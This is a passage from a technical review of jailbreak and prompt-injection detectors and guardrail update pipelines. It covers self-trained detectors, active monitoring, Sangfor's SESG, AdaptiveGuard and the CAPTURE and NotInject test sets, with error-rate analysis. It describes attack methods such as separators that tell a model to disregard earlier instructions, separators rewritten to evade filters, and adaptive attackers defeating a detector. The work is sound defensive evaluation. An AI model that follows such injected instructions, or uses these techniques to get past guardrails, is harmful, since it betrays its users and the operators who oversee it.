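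When the first version was trained on only a week of human labels, it made more mistakes and passed them on to later versions, and retraining every two months brought no benefit. With a full month of human labels, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining, with a miss rate of 0.3% in the last month of data.

Attempts to save computing power worked less well. When the researchers retrained on only the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, the miss rate at 1% false positives rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, compared with 2.0% without any retraining. A design that trained only a final layer on top of a frozen model had a miss rate of 3.6% without retraining, 4.4% with its own labels and 0.1% with human labels. These are single runs, so the small differences between self-training and no retraining could be noise, but the larger gap between self-training and human labels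 is less likely to be.

A team that relies on self-training may not notice when it stops working, because the only new labels come from the detector itself. Updating only after a confirmed miss, as in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, avoids this problem. A team can also watch the detector's scores for sudden changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the latest scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In 86.8% of runs on artificial streams with a known point of change, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With windows of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

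Those streams switched from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones, a far bigger change than one new exploit would cause. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, about nine windows in ten contain no attack, so this monitor would probably miss a new exploit until it became very common. False alarms also became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed production traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

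### Active monitoring

For techniques that look nothing like the old ones, Piet and colleagues built a second method, active monitoring. It needs no labelled attacks, because it tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. A universal jailbreak has to unlock many kinds of harmful answer, so the system checks for that:

1. The main model answers the prompt, and a moderation classifier checks the answer. If the answer is harmless, the process stops.
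2. GPT-4o-mini separates the prompt into a template and a payload. In a trial it got this right 95% of the time.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends each to Mistral-7B. Each request belongs to a different category of harm.
4. The moderation classifier identifies the kind of harm in each answer. If there are at least five kinds, the system counts the template as a jailbreak.

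Given a long role-play prompt, the model may continue the original story instead of answering the inserted request, producing ten harmful answers of the same kind. The system counts kinds of harm, so it counts these answers as one and doesn't label the prompt a universal jailbreak.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks, including failed ones. Active monitoring missed 18.5% of all jailbreaks, mainly because its first step discards attempts that fail. Missing a failed attempt does little harm, since the model has already resisted it, but a fair comparison of the two methods uses the same set of attacks for both.

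Active monitoring did much better than the self-trained detector on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested both on two methods absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN, which automatically search for text that breaks a model's safety training. They generated 24 exploits with GCG and 32 with AutoDAN and combined each with 50 harmful requests. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79% for GCG and 51% for AutoDAN, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. Active monitoring missed most of the others because GPT-4o-mini could not isolate the exploit when part of the text was meaningless.

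The method misses other attacks because of how it works. A jailbreak written for a single request fails when the system inserts a different one. A working exploit with a mild request may never get past the first step, although a later use with a worse request probably would. Some templates were so long that Mistral had almost no room left to answer. The method also relies on Mistral being vulnerable to whatever works on the service's main model. It would also miss many prompt injections, because an instruction to forward someone's email, for example, need not produce harmful text.

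The researchers also used active monitoring to check the prompts that the self-trained detector had let through. They report that 57% of the missed jailbreaks had produced harmful answers and that active monitoring caught 75% of those. These percentages probably describe only a handful of jailbreaks. The nine months after the training period contain about 3,500 jailbreaks, so a 0.2% miss rate would leave seven missed. Four of those would have produced harmful answers, and active monitoring would have caught three. The false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, which is nearly 20 more false alarms for perhaps three more attacks caught. That ratio would be worse in a live service, where attacks are rarer. Piet and colleagues see the method mainly as a way to find new threats for analysts to review.

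### Simulated popularity and missing attackers

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector's miss rate varied by only ±0.06 percentage points over the ten runs. But all ten runs used the same attacks, so this margin covers only the randomness in training, not how results would vary with a different set of exploits. Near-duplicates add little information about that, so the effective sample size is closer to 76 plus the number of separate techniques in the forum posts than to 3,000.

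The simulation may also have made change look slower than it was. Novices choose by accumulated votes, so old favourites keep appearing in the sample for months, whether or not anyone still used them. Linear interpolation between archived copies smooths out sudden jumps in popularity. Self-training works only when change is slow, so this bias would make it look more effective than it is. The rule that an exploit enters on its peak day has the opposite effect, since it removes the quiet period before the exploit became popular. The forum posts have real dates, but they make up less than a quarter of the jailbreaks.

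Piet and colleagues limited the dataset to universal jailbreaks that work in a single message. They argue that these are the most common because people can share and reuse them. The dataset can't show whether attacks that take several messages or serve one purpose change at a different speed.

Self-training didn't poison the detector in this replay, but nobody wrote these exploits in response to it, so the result doesn't cover deliberate poisoning. An attacker who knew about the self-training could send prompts designed to get benign labels, so that retraining would teach the detector to accept the attack that followed.

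### Evidence from dated traffic

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, studied over two million real conversations and used WildChat to look for changes over time. Users' messages did not become noticeably more toxic or complex. The model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to model updates. These results are only loosely consistent with jailbreaks changing slowly, because two exploits that use different techniques can score the same on complexity measures such as vocabulary variety and compressibility. The researchers also counted any exchange with a toxic message and a toxic reply as a successful jailbreak, even if the user had simply asked for toxic content.

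Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected injections that a live browser agent, which reads web pages for its users, encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. They dated each one because Piet and colleagues had found that jailbreaks drift over time. They also labelled each injection by type, position on the page and attacker's goal, and counted combinations that had not appeared in an earlier quarter.

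| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | New combinations per 1,000 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 128 |
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 21 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 10 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 10 |
| July–21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that new combinations keep appearing. A test set frozen at the end of 2025 would lack 133 of the 614 combinations. The early counts are high partly because everything is new when collection starts, but the rate of new combinations kept falling in 2026, which suggests that the kinds of attack change fairly slowly. However, these counts exclude new wording within an old combination, which a detector could still miss.

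The mix of attacks also changed. Injections that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of the total in late 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. If a detector missed 20% of these and 5% of everything else, its overall miss rate would rise from 8.2% to 10.2%, even if attackers used no new techniques.

The collection includes a page only if the agent's own classifier or one of 25 text patterns flagged it. Like other logs built from alarms, it therefore lacks the attacks that nothing flagged, and the most novel injections are the most likely to have evaded both checks. The researchers combine all dates when they report scores for their own detectors, so the scores don't show how those detectors would perform on attacks from after a cutoff date.

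Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who do react. They ran 1,024 tasks against seven agents. The original injections, replayed unchanged, succeeded in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. A program then rewrote each failed injection using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in all, and success rose to between 31% and 95%. They then put their own detector in front of one of the agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. With it in place, attacks succeeded in 1.4% of tasks on the first attempt and in 84.2% within 64 attempts. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 were on pages that the detector had passed.

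## A production guardrail that is retested after every update

Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on attacks they had already collected. A company has to find out what its detector misses while customers are using it. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail detector with 1.7 billion parameters that reads a single request, or a request with its reply. Since April 2026 the company has updated the detector with SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), a system that *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes. When people confirm a failure, SESG generates training data about it, retrains the detector and tests the new version before release.

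Sangfor's staff used to do all of this by hand. They labelled a batch of examples, trained the detector, looked at its mistakes and started again, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat. They could handle three or four threats a month.

### From thirty examples to four thousand

Sangfor's blue team, its defensive security staff, collects new attacks from customers, internal attack exercises, preprints and security forums. Some threats disguise a familiar kind of harm, such as a harmful request rewritten in classical Chinese. Others look ordinary but involve a kind of harm the detector hasn't learned to recognize. For example, a bank might notice that requests for gambling advice are getting through. After confirming a threat, the team writes a description of it, including how it differs from harmless text, and attaches at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.

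For a new technique, a language model derives rewriting rules from the examples for features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and framing. SESG then applies combinations of these rules to plain requests from a pool of over 50,000 harmful and 50,000 benign ones that staff have already labelled. The rules should change a request's form but not its intent, so each rewritten request keeps its label. The pool spans ten categories of harm, so the detector is exposed to the technique in many kinds of request, including kinds missing from the original examples.

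SESG also rewrites harmless requests, because if every classical Chinese text in the training data were harmful, the detector could learn to block all classical Chinese. For a new kind of harm, the generator imitates the examples, and all the benign samples stay on the same topic. A question about how banks detect illicit gambling money uses many of the same words as a request for a betting strategy, so the detector has to learn to separate them by purpose.

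Each round produces about 4,000 samples, half harmful and half benign. Three language models write the samples, partly because each model refuses some of the requests.

An earlier experiment tested how much such variants help. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model try to write 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and trained an input classifier on them. This cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, but that of altered versions of those strategies by a factor of only more than 15. With training on repeated copies of the observed examples alone, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists the same approach among the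 company's ways of fixing newly discovered jailbreaks.

### Checking the samples and keeping the hard ones

Rewriting can turn a harmful request into a harmless remark about literature, so the inherited label may be wrong. SESG therefore has a language model check every sample against rules based on the blue team's description of the boundary, and sends failed samples back for repair. Just asking the model whether a text is harmful doesn't work well, because a betting guide and a warning against betting share most of their words. The generator works from the same boundary description, so an error in that description could get past the check.

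SESG then checks the whole batch. A new technique must appear with all ten categories of harm, and 20–30% of its benign samples must closely resemble harmful ones. For a new kind of harm, all of the benign samples must closely resemble harmful ones.

In the last step, SESG chooses which samples to keep by having the deployed detector label each one eight times. A sample counts as hard if the detector gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard samples. It also adds easy ones, up to half as many as the hard ones for the label the detector handles better and up to a quarter as many for the other label.

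On gambling, the original detector caught only 43% of the harmful test cases, so most of the hard samples were harmful. The reported training-set sizes imply that 1,520 harmful and 560 benign samples were hard. SESG added 380 easy harmful samples and 280 easy benign ones, bringing the total to 2,740 of the original 4,000.

This selection mainly saves training data. On gambling, the detector reached an F1 of 98.6 with the selected samples and 97.3 with all 4,000, a difference of seven attacks and two false alarms. On role-play attacks, the scores were nearly equal. Dropping all the easy samples cut F1 on gambling to 90.1. The researchers report a similar drop on role-play, from 98.4 to 89.4, but 89.4 is probably a mistake. It is identical to the recall, and the published recall and false-positive rate give an F1 of 93.6.

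### The release rule

Each round trains a fresh copy of the base model on all the data kept so far. Examples of old threats therefore stay in the training set, and the team can discard a bad round without any trace of it remaining in the next version. SESG then tests the new version on the new threat and on the earlier ones:

- If F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points, SESG releases the version.
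- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new data.
- In all other cases, SESG trains the version further with reinforcement learning, which penalises misses more heavily than false alarms, and tests it again.

After two failures, people take over.

The limit on losses applies only to the change since the previous version. The score for a threat could fall four points in each of five updates, from 97 to 77, and every version would still pass. Adding a limit on the total loss since the first version trained on that threat would prevent this. In practice, Sangfor's scores stayed high. F1 on classical Chinese fell from 96.7 to 95.2 over three updates but recovered to 96.2 by the sixth version.

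Even a single five-point drop can hide a large loss of recall. The first version of the detector that could recognise dangerous safety advice missed two of the 128 harmful test cases and raised no false alarms. The next version could have missed 14 and still passed.

The rule also doesn't cover threats that the detector hasn't learned yet. In the role-play round, reinforcement learning raised F1 on every threat the detector had been trained on. But it lowered F1 from 73.2 to 68.7 on requests disguised in mathematical notation, which came up in the next round.

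Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, use a stricter rule for a guardrail made of written policies. They accept an update only if overall F1 stays level or rises, and otherwise revert to the old version. This prevents a gradual decline on the test data, but overall F1 can stay level even if the guardrail stops detecting one type of threat. On a small test set, a single changed verdict could also block a useful update. Peng and colleagues instead adjusted the classifier's threshold after retraining to keep the refusal rate the same.

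A release score's meaning also depends on where the test attacks come from. SESG's test sets come mainly from production traffic and exclude the examples that started each round. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a similar cycle at Google that uses synthetic test data. Staff catalogue newly found injections, a generator expands them into variants, and the team splits the variants into training and validation sets before retraining its classifiers. Variants of one attack can therefore end up in both sets, which could inflate the score just as near-copies in a replay could. Google also attacks applications such as Gmail and Docs with each defence switched on and off to measure how much the defence helps the whole system. Gavish gives no detection rates, and the 75% improvement he reports is in the generation of synthetic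 data.

### Six threats over six versions

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports results for six threats, each of which led to a new version of the detector. Version 0 is the one Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. The last three columns give F1 scores.

| Threat | Harmful / benign test cases | Version 0 | Version that learned it | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 1,039 / 898 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
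| False territorial claims | 2,034 / 1,795 | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 / 56 | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 357 / 399 | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 1,260 / 643 | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 413 / 497 | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Some of this improvement comes from the test sets, which include the production detector's own mistakes and so lower its starting scores. The researchers trained three other base models on Sangfor's original data, without the six new threats, and these already scored 88 to 90 on classical Chinese. The production detector's 72.7 was therefore largely a weakness of that model. But the other models scored only 17 to 20 on false territorial claims and 43 to 48 on gambling, so those weaknesses did come from gaps in the original training data.

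From April to June 2026, fifteen threats required an update, and SESG closed fourteen of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a low-resource language (one with little text for training language models), and handed it to the blue team. The researchers attribute the failures to the models that generate the samples, which write poorly in such languages.

A normal round takes about 16 hours: two for people to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, five to generate samples, three to check them and six to train. Reinforcement learning adds about eight hours. SESG therefore takes a fifth to three fifths as long as the manual process. These times exclude the period before anyone notices the threat, when attackers may already be using it.

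Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper, so the company is evaluating its own product. Its staff also confirmed the threats and wrote some of the benign test cases. The researchers released the test sets, so others can at least run their own detectors on them.

### Converting F1 into error rates

Version 0 scored an F1 of 84.1 on role-play, catching 97.4% of the harmful cases but also flagging 66.9% of the benign ones. About two thirds of the cases are harmful, so a detector that flagged every input would score 79.7. The 66.9% doesn't estimate the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, because the benign cases include requests that Sangfor's detector had wrongly blocked. Still, the main problem with role-play was false alarms, although SESG's purpose is to respond to missed threats.

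The release rule allows high false-positive rates too. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

If a version caught all 128 cases of dangerous advice, it could flag 13 of the 56 benign cases, or 23%, and still have an F1 above 95. On gambling, where benign cases outnumber harmful ones, the same rule would allow a false-positive rate of only 9%. The versions that SESG released had much lower false-positive rates, 1.5% on gambling and 1.7% on role-play. A separate limit on false positives would guarantee such rates, which a rule based on F1 doesn't. Tests for over-defence, the blocking of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, need enough benign cases to measure the false-positive rate.

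To check whether the detector had learned more than the quirks of Sangfor's traffic, the researchers also tested it on attacks from three published methods. These sets contain no benign cases, so false alarms are impossible and precision is always 100%. With r for recall, F1 becomes 2r / (1 + r), which gives:

r = F1 / (2 − F1)

For an F1 of 0.940, recall is 0.940 / 1.060, or 88.7%. The table converts the scores for versions 0 and 6.

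| Attack set | Attacks | F1, version 0 | Recall, version 0 | F1, version 6 | Recall, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-BOS (classical Chinese) | 500 | 74.8 | 60% | 94.0 | 89% |
| DeepInception (role-play) | 529 | 82.2 | 70% | 97.1 | 94% |
| LogicBreak (logical notation) | 500 | 71.5 | 56% | 92.4 | 86% |

Recall rose a great deal on these sets, which SESG had not trained on, so the improvement extends beyond Sangfor's own traffic. But version 6 still missed about 157 of the 1,529 attacks, or one in ten, which is easy to overlook in the F1 scores. The scores also don't show which detector is better. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a smaller public detector, scored 97.8 on DeepInception, slightly more than version 6, without any update for the threat, but that may just be because it flags role-play more readily.

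### Threats that set off no alarm

SESG can only close threats that somebody has noticed, so it misses the rest, as a log built from alarms does. The success rate of fourteen in fifteen excludes any threat that neither customers nor the blue team found.

SESG has an automatic aid for finding new kinds of harm. It measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest training samples and keeps the most distant conversations. If at least 30 of these form a cluster, the blue team reviews it, so an attack that appears only a few times won't trigger this review. SESG relies on people to find new jailbreak techniques because the researchers consider automatic detection unreliable. They also keep human confirmation to make it harder for attackers to poison the training data.

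Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried updates without this confirmation in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their detector is a version of GPT-2, a small language model, with a trigger for unfamiliar prompts. The trigger measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from those of the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training prompts vary in each direction. A prompt counts as new if it is further from its nearer average than 99% of the training prompts are from theirs. The detector then updates a small share of its parameters.

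Yang and colleagues tested the trigger on ten known jailbreak techniques, some of which use ciphers or computer code. It had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%. The detector then needed a median of two updates to reach its best score on each technique, and it kept an F1 of about 85% on ordinary prompts. However, the trigger caught 992 of the 1,050 jailbreaks, and the researchers left the other 58 out of both the update data and the test data. The results therefore don't show whether the updates would help with attacks that the trigger misses.

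Sangfor's researchers ran AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. The trigger did not fire on false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, which read like ordinary statements, so AdaptiveGuard never learned them. Its F1 was 18.8 on the territorial claims and 70.1 on the safety advice. On the other four threats, the trigger flagged only 20–60% of the samples. The researchers trained AdaptiveGuard on the full batches anyway, and it still scored below SESG on all six threats. They were comparing a rival with their own system on threats from their own customers, so the gap may differ in size elsewhere. But the trigger's failure to fire follows from AdaptiveGuard's design, because a prompt that resembles ordinary traffic doesn't start an update.

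After learning from all the available samples, AdaptiveGuard caught every held-out attack translated into Zulu. This result covers only one language, but it supports the Sangfor researchers' view that poor samples caused their failure on low-resource languages.

Broadhurst and colleagues look for gaps by running a general-purpose guardrail alongside their specialised one. They treat any conversation that only the general guardrail flags as a possible miss, and an attacking model then writes variations on it. In their test, this method found eight such conversations and produced 24 test cases. It does not pick up threats that both guardrails miss.

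*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a jailbreak attacker together with the guardrail. Such a system can find weaknesses before a customer reports them, but only those its attacker can exploit.

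## Synthetic injections built from the parts of known attacks

SESG creates new attacks by applying rewriting rules to requests that people have already labelled. Another method is to split known attacks into parts and place those parts in new contexts. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) did this in *CAPTURE* to test whether detectors that read a single user message still recognise an injection when it follows a sensible question to, for example, a travel assistant. They also generated harmless messages with the same structure, so the test measures false alarms as well as misses.

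### Splitting and recombining

The structure comes from *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), which introduced an automated attack tool called HouYi. Each attack has three parts:

- The task text is an ordinary request for the application. With an email-writing assistant, it might ask for a message to a colleague about a deadline.
- The separator breaks away from that request. A crude one tells the model to disregard what came before, and a subtle one just changes the subject.
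- The injected instruction is what the attacker wants, such as the application's hidden instructions or the text of a phishing email.

Kholkar and Ahuja chose six domains: shopping, Covid, films, shares, travel and Python programming. They then built the attacks in five steps:

1. For each domain they took 60 questions from a public dataset and divided them into training, test and validation groups. GPT-4o expanded each group to 100 questions, which became the task texts.
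2. GPT-4o split attacks from three public collections into separators and injected instructions.
3. The researchers added instructions that use other strategies, from a list of 32 that came out of HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking contest.
4. GPT-4o rewrote the separators to make them less conspicuous, avoiding the phrases that security filters look for.
5. The researchers combined the new separators and the instructions with task texts from each domain.

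| | Original questions per domain | After expansion | Attacks | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 | 100 | 1,274 | 339 |
| Test and validation | 15 each | 100 each | 641 | 171 |

The published error rates fit about 640 attacks and about 340 benign prompts per domain, although the last two columns read like totals for all six domains. One detector missed 0.47% of the attacks on shares, which is three in 641 and would be impossible with a sixth as many attacks. The benign count is twice the stated 171, perhaps because the researchers pooled the test and validation prompts.

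### Many prompts from few techniques

Recombining parts produces large test sets with little effort. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 37 real applications, 185 injected tasks and 21 attack instructions. Multiplying the three gives 143,745, the number of queries they report. But each of the 21 attack instructions appears in 6,845 of those queries. ASB, a public benchmark for agents, is a more extreme case. According to Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, its 2,000 attack templates reuse the same 400 tool names, so there can be only five different wrappers.

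CAPTURE has about 3,840 test attacks across the six domains. The count is nearly the same in each domain, which suggests the researchers reused the same separators and instructions throughout. If so, the test contains about 640 distinct attacks, each repeated in six settings. Those 640 aren't independent either, because many share a technique.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is:

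n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the 641 attacks were spread evenly over the 32 listed strategies, about 20 to each, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size would be 641 / 10.5, or 61. For a detector that misses 25% of the attacks, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about ±11 percentage points, compared with ±3.4 points for 641 independent attacks. Nobody has published the real correlation for CAPTURE. A tester can estimate it by recording which source attack each prompt came from and checking how often variants of the same attack get the same verdict.

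### Harmless text with suspicious words

Over-defence often arises because a detector has learned to associate certain words with attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built the NotInject test for this. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of benign prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks, such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these words, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand.

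Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99% of these benign sentences. ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 24% of those with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. Li and Liu compare such results with random guessing at 50%, but that is a poor baseline for a set with no attacks, since a detector that never flags anything classifies every sentence correctly. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.3% of the sentences, but it caught just 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests.

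To reduce over-defence in their own detector, also called InjecGuard, Li and Liu gave it every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so the detector was biased against any it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector.

| Harmless sentences added | False-positive rate on NotInject | Recall on attacks |
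|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Up to 1,000 sentences, the retraining improved both figures over the starting point. Beyond that it cost recall, much as a higher threshold does.

Newer guard models do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. Several of the models in that comparison mainly screen for harmful content, though, and a model that doesn't screen for injections is unlikely to react to their vocabulary.

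CAPTURE's benign half uses NotInject's trigger words in full requests. For each request, GPT-4o wrote a task text, a separator containing a trigger word, and a harmless instruction that suits the domain. A detector therefore can't pass by treating every change of subject as an attack. The wording is sometimes odd, so the false-positive rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. In one published example, a user looking for flights asks for them to be "devoid of any layovers".

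### Error rates in six domains

Kholkar and Ahuja tested five detectors and two general language models prompted to act as detectors. They also trained CaptureGuard, three small classifiers for Python, films and shares, on the generated training data plus the 20 public datasets used for InjecGuard. The table lists Python separately because it differed so much from the other domains.

| Detector | Miss rate, Python | Miss rate, other domains | False-positive rate, Python | False-positive rate, other domains |
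|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.6% | 15.0–29.2% | 27.1% | 43.3–82.3% |
| InjecGuard | 35.7% | 98.3–100% | 0.9% | 98.3–99.7% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 24.1% | 99.7–100% |
| Deepset | 0% | 0.5–1.4% | 100% | 16.9–83.1% |
| Fmops | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 7.3–16.4% | 2.6% | 3.1–13.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 64.0–76.4% | 62.5% | 20.1–30.2% |
| CaptureGuard | 0% | 0–0.2% | 2.1% | 0–2.1% |

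PromptGuard caught every attack, but outside the Python domain it also flagged nearly every harmless prompt. ProtectAI's classifier caught 85% of the travel attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless travel prompts, so it could barely tell them apart. Of the systems that Kholkar and Ahuja didn't train, only GPT-4o separated attacks from harmless prompts well in all six domains.

Two rows look like mistakes in the test. Outside Python, InjecGuard misclassified nearly every prompt, which it could hardly have done without being able to tell attacks from harmless prompts. With its two labels swapped, it would have missed at most 1.7% of the attacks and flagged at most 1.8% of the harmless prompts. The Fmops classifier flagged none of nearly 6,000 prompts, yet in Li and Liu's tests it flagged 94% of NotInject and caught 94% of the attacks. Swapped labels would also explain why it flagged nothing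 here.

InjecGuard's result has another possible explanation. GPT-4o removed suspicious phrases from the attacks and added trigger words to the harmless prompts, so a detector that relied on such wording would misclassify both. But Li and Liu trained InjecGuard specifically not to rely on trigger words. Kholkar and Ahuja don't explain either detector's figures, and it would be unwise to judge the detectors by them until somebody reruns the test.

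CaptureGuard scored near-perfectly on new prompts made the same way as its training prompts, but it did worse than InjecGuard on outside data. It flagged 21% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, against InjecGuard's 13%, although its training data included harmless prompts built around NotInject's own trigger words. On BIPIA, a set of indirect injections, it caught 55% of the attacks and InjecGuard caught 68%. (The paper's main text gives 66% for CaptureGuard and describes the two results as comparable, but the appendix gives 54.77%.) Part of the gap may arise because CaptureGuard's training inputs were cut off at 64 tokens, roughly 50 words, and InjecGuard's at 512. An injection deep inside an email would fall outside the shorter window.

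### Checking a generated set

A generated attack may not work on any model. Kholkar and Ahuja do not report testing their attacks on a target, so some of the rewritten separators may be too mild to divert a model from its task. Cui and colleagues found that complex attack instructions worked less well than simple ones, which suggests that elaborate rewriting can weaken an attack. Attacks written by people often fail too. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two injection contests achieved their goal.

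The remedy is to run each attack several times on an unprotected model to see whether it works before using it in a test. Suppose a detector misses 160 of 640 attacks, a miss rate of 25%, but only 200 of the 640 work. The detector misses half of the working attacks if 100 of its misses are among them, but only 5% if ten are. An attack that fails on one model may work on another, so it makes sense to report the attacks that fail separately instead of deleting them.

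The tester also needs a reliable way to tell whether an attack worked. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used HouYi but replaced its scoring, which relied on a language model and was often inaccurate. The new scoring checked for a fixed marker word at the end of the reply if the attack tried to alter the reply, or for something like a date if it tried to extract information. The marker is the safer check because a travel assistant's normal reply might well contain a date. Running the task text without the injection shows how often a check passes by accident.

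Labels can be wrong even if the attack works. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that the same instruction may be an injection or a legitimate request, depending on what the user wants and what the system allows. One of CAPTURE's Python attacks asks for a function that extracts environment variables, settings that often hold passwords. That is dangerous if the assistant can read a company's server, but a developer might ask for the same function while debugging. A reviewer can't label the request without knowing what the application is allowed to do.

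People who reviewed GPT-4o's verdicts in CAPTURE disagreed with about 10% of them. GPT-4o's error rates are about that high, so some of its errors may really be wrong labels. Possible labelling errors also make CaptureGuard's scores suspicious. If 2% of the attacks were harmless prompts with the wrong label, a perfect detector would appear to miss about 2% of the attacks. CaptureGuard missed at most 0.2%. Either the labels are almost all correct, or CaptureGuard learned something that correlates with them, such as GPT-4o's phrasing.

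Duplicates are harder to find in recombined attacks than in a log. Suppose two prompts share a separator and instruction totaling 20 words, but each has a different 20-word task text. If no other words repeat, the prompts have 20 of 60 words in common, an overlap of 33%, and a filter for near-copies would probably keep both. Comparing only the separators and instructions reveals the copying. CAPTURE needs this check because all three of its attack collections are also in the training data of InjecGuard and CaptureGuard, so individual instructions may appear in both training and testing. Kholkar and Ahuja split the questions between training and testing, but don't mention keeping all variants of one source attack in the same set.

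GPT-4o expanded the task texts, rewrote the separators and wrote the harmless prompts, and it was also one of the detectors tested. Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge that this may bias GPT-4o's score. CaptureGuard has a related advantage because it was trained on GPT-4o's writing. A second test set generated by a different model would show how much each detector's score depends on GPT-4o having written the first.

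Training a simple classifier on the separators alone is also a quick check for giveaways. The separators aren't supposed to determine the label, so the classifier should do no better than chance. In CAPTURE it might do very well, because GPT-4o removed suspicious wording from the separators in one half and added it in the other.

### Invented attacks and realistic settings

A synthetic attack reflects its author's idea of an attack, and real attackers may prefer other methods. CAPTURE assumes that the attacker directly sends one message containing a plausible question, a change of subject and a demand. It lists the absence of indirect and multi-message attacks as a limitation, and notes that its source datasets restrict its variety. Damianakis and Psounis compared templates from thirteen benchmarks with a sample from *LLMail-Inject*, a contest where people could adapt their attacks to live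 defences. Disguised or encoded text appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the contest entries, and imitation of trusted formatting in 35% and 76% respectively. This is only one contest, about one email assistant, but the differences are large. Shire and Kim similarly report that the more than 126,000 attacks written by players of Tensor Trust, an online game, have structured, compositional patterns that automatically generated prompts lack. At least one benchmark of detectors excludes synthetic prompts.

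Kholkar and Ahuja reply that public datasets are too generic. Training on bare attacks gives a detector few examples of injections that fit the application around them. Other work supports their view that the setting matters. Cui and colleagues found that real applications were more vulnerable than the ones researchers usually build for tests. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *PIArena* that defences generalise poorly across tasks and perform worst when the injected task resembles the user's own.

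That is a good argument for realistic settings, but they don't require invented attacks. A tester could put recorded attacks, word for word, into realistic task texts. Running four versions of each attack would separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the rewriting: the original alone, the original in a task text, the rewritten version alone, and the rewritten version in a task text. Kholkar and Ahuja report results only for the last version, so the misses in their table could come from the setting, the rewriting or both.

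## Choosing synthetic attacks from a taxonomy and counting coverage

A set of recombined attacks can contain only the techniques in its sources. To find out what is missing, a tester needs a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of attack. The tester can then count the kinds a test set contains and have a language model write attacks of the missing kinds. The count depends heavily on who wrote the list and how they divided attacks into kinds.

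### Nine properties of an injection

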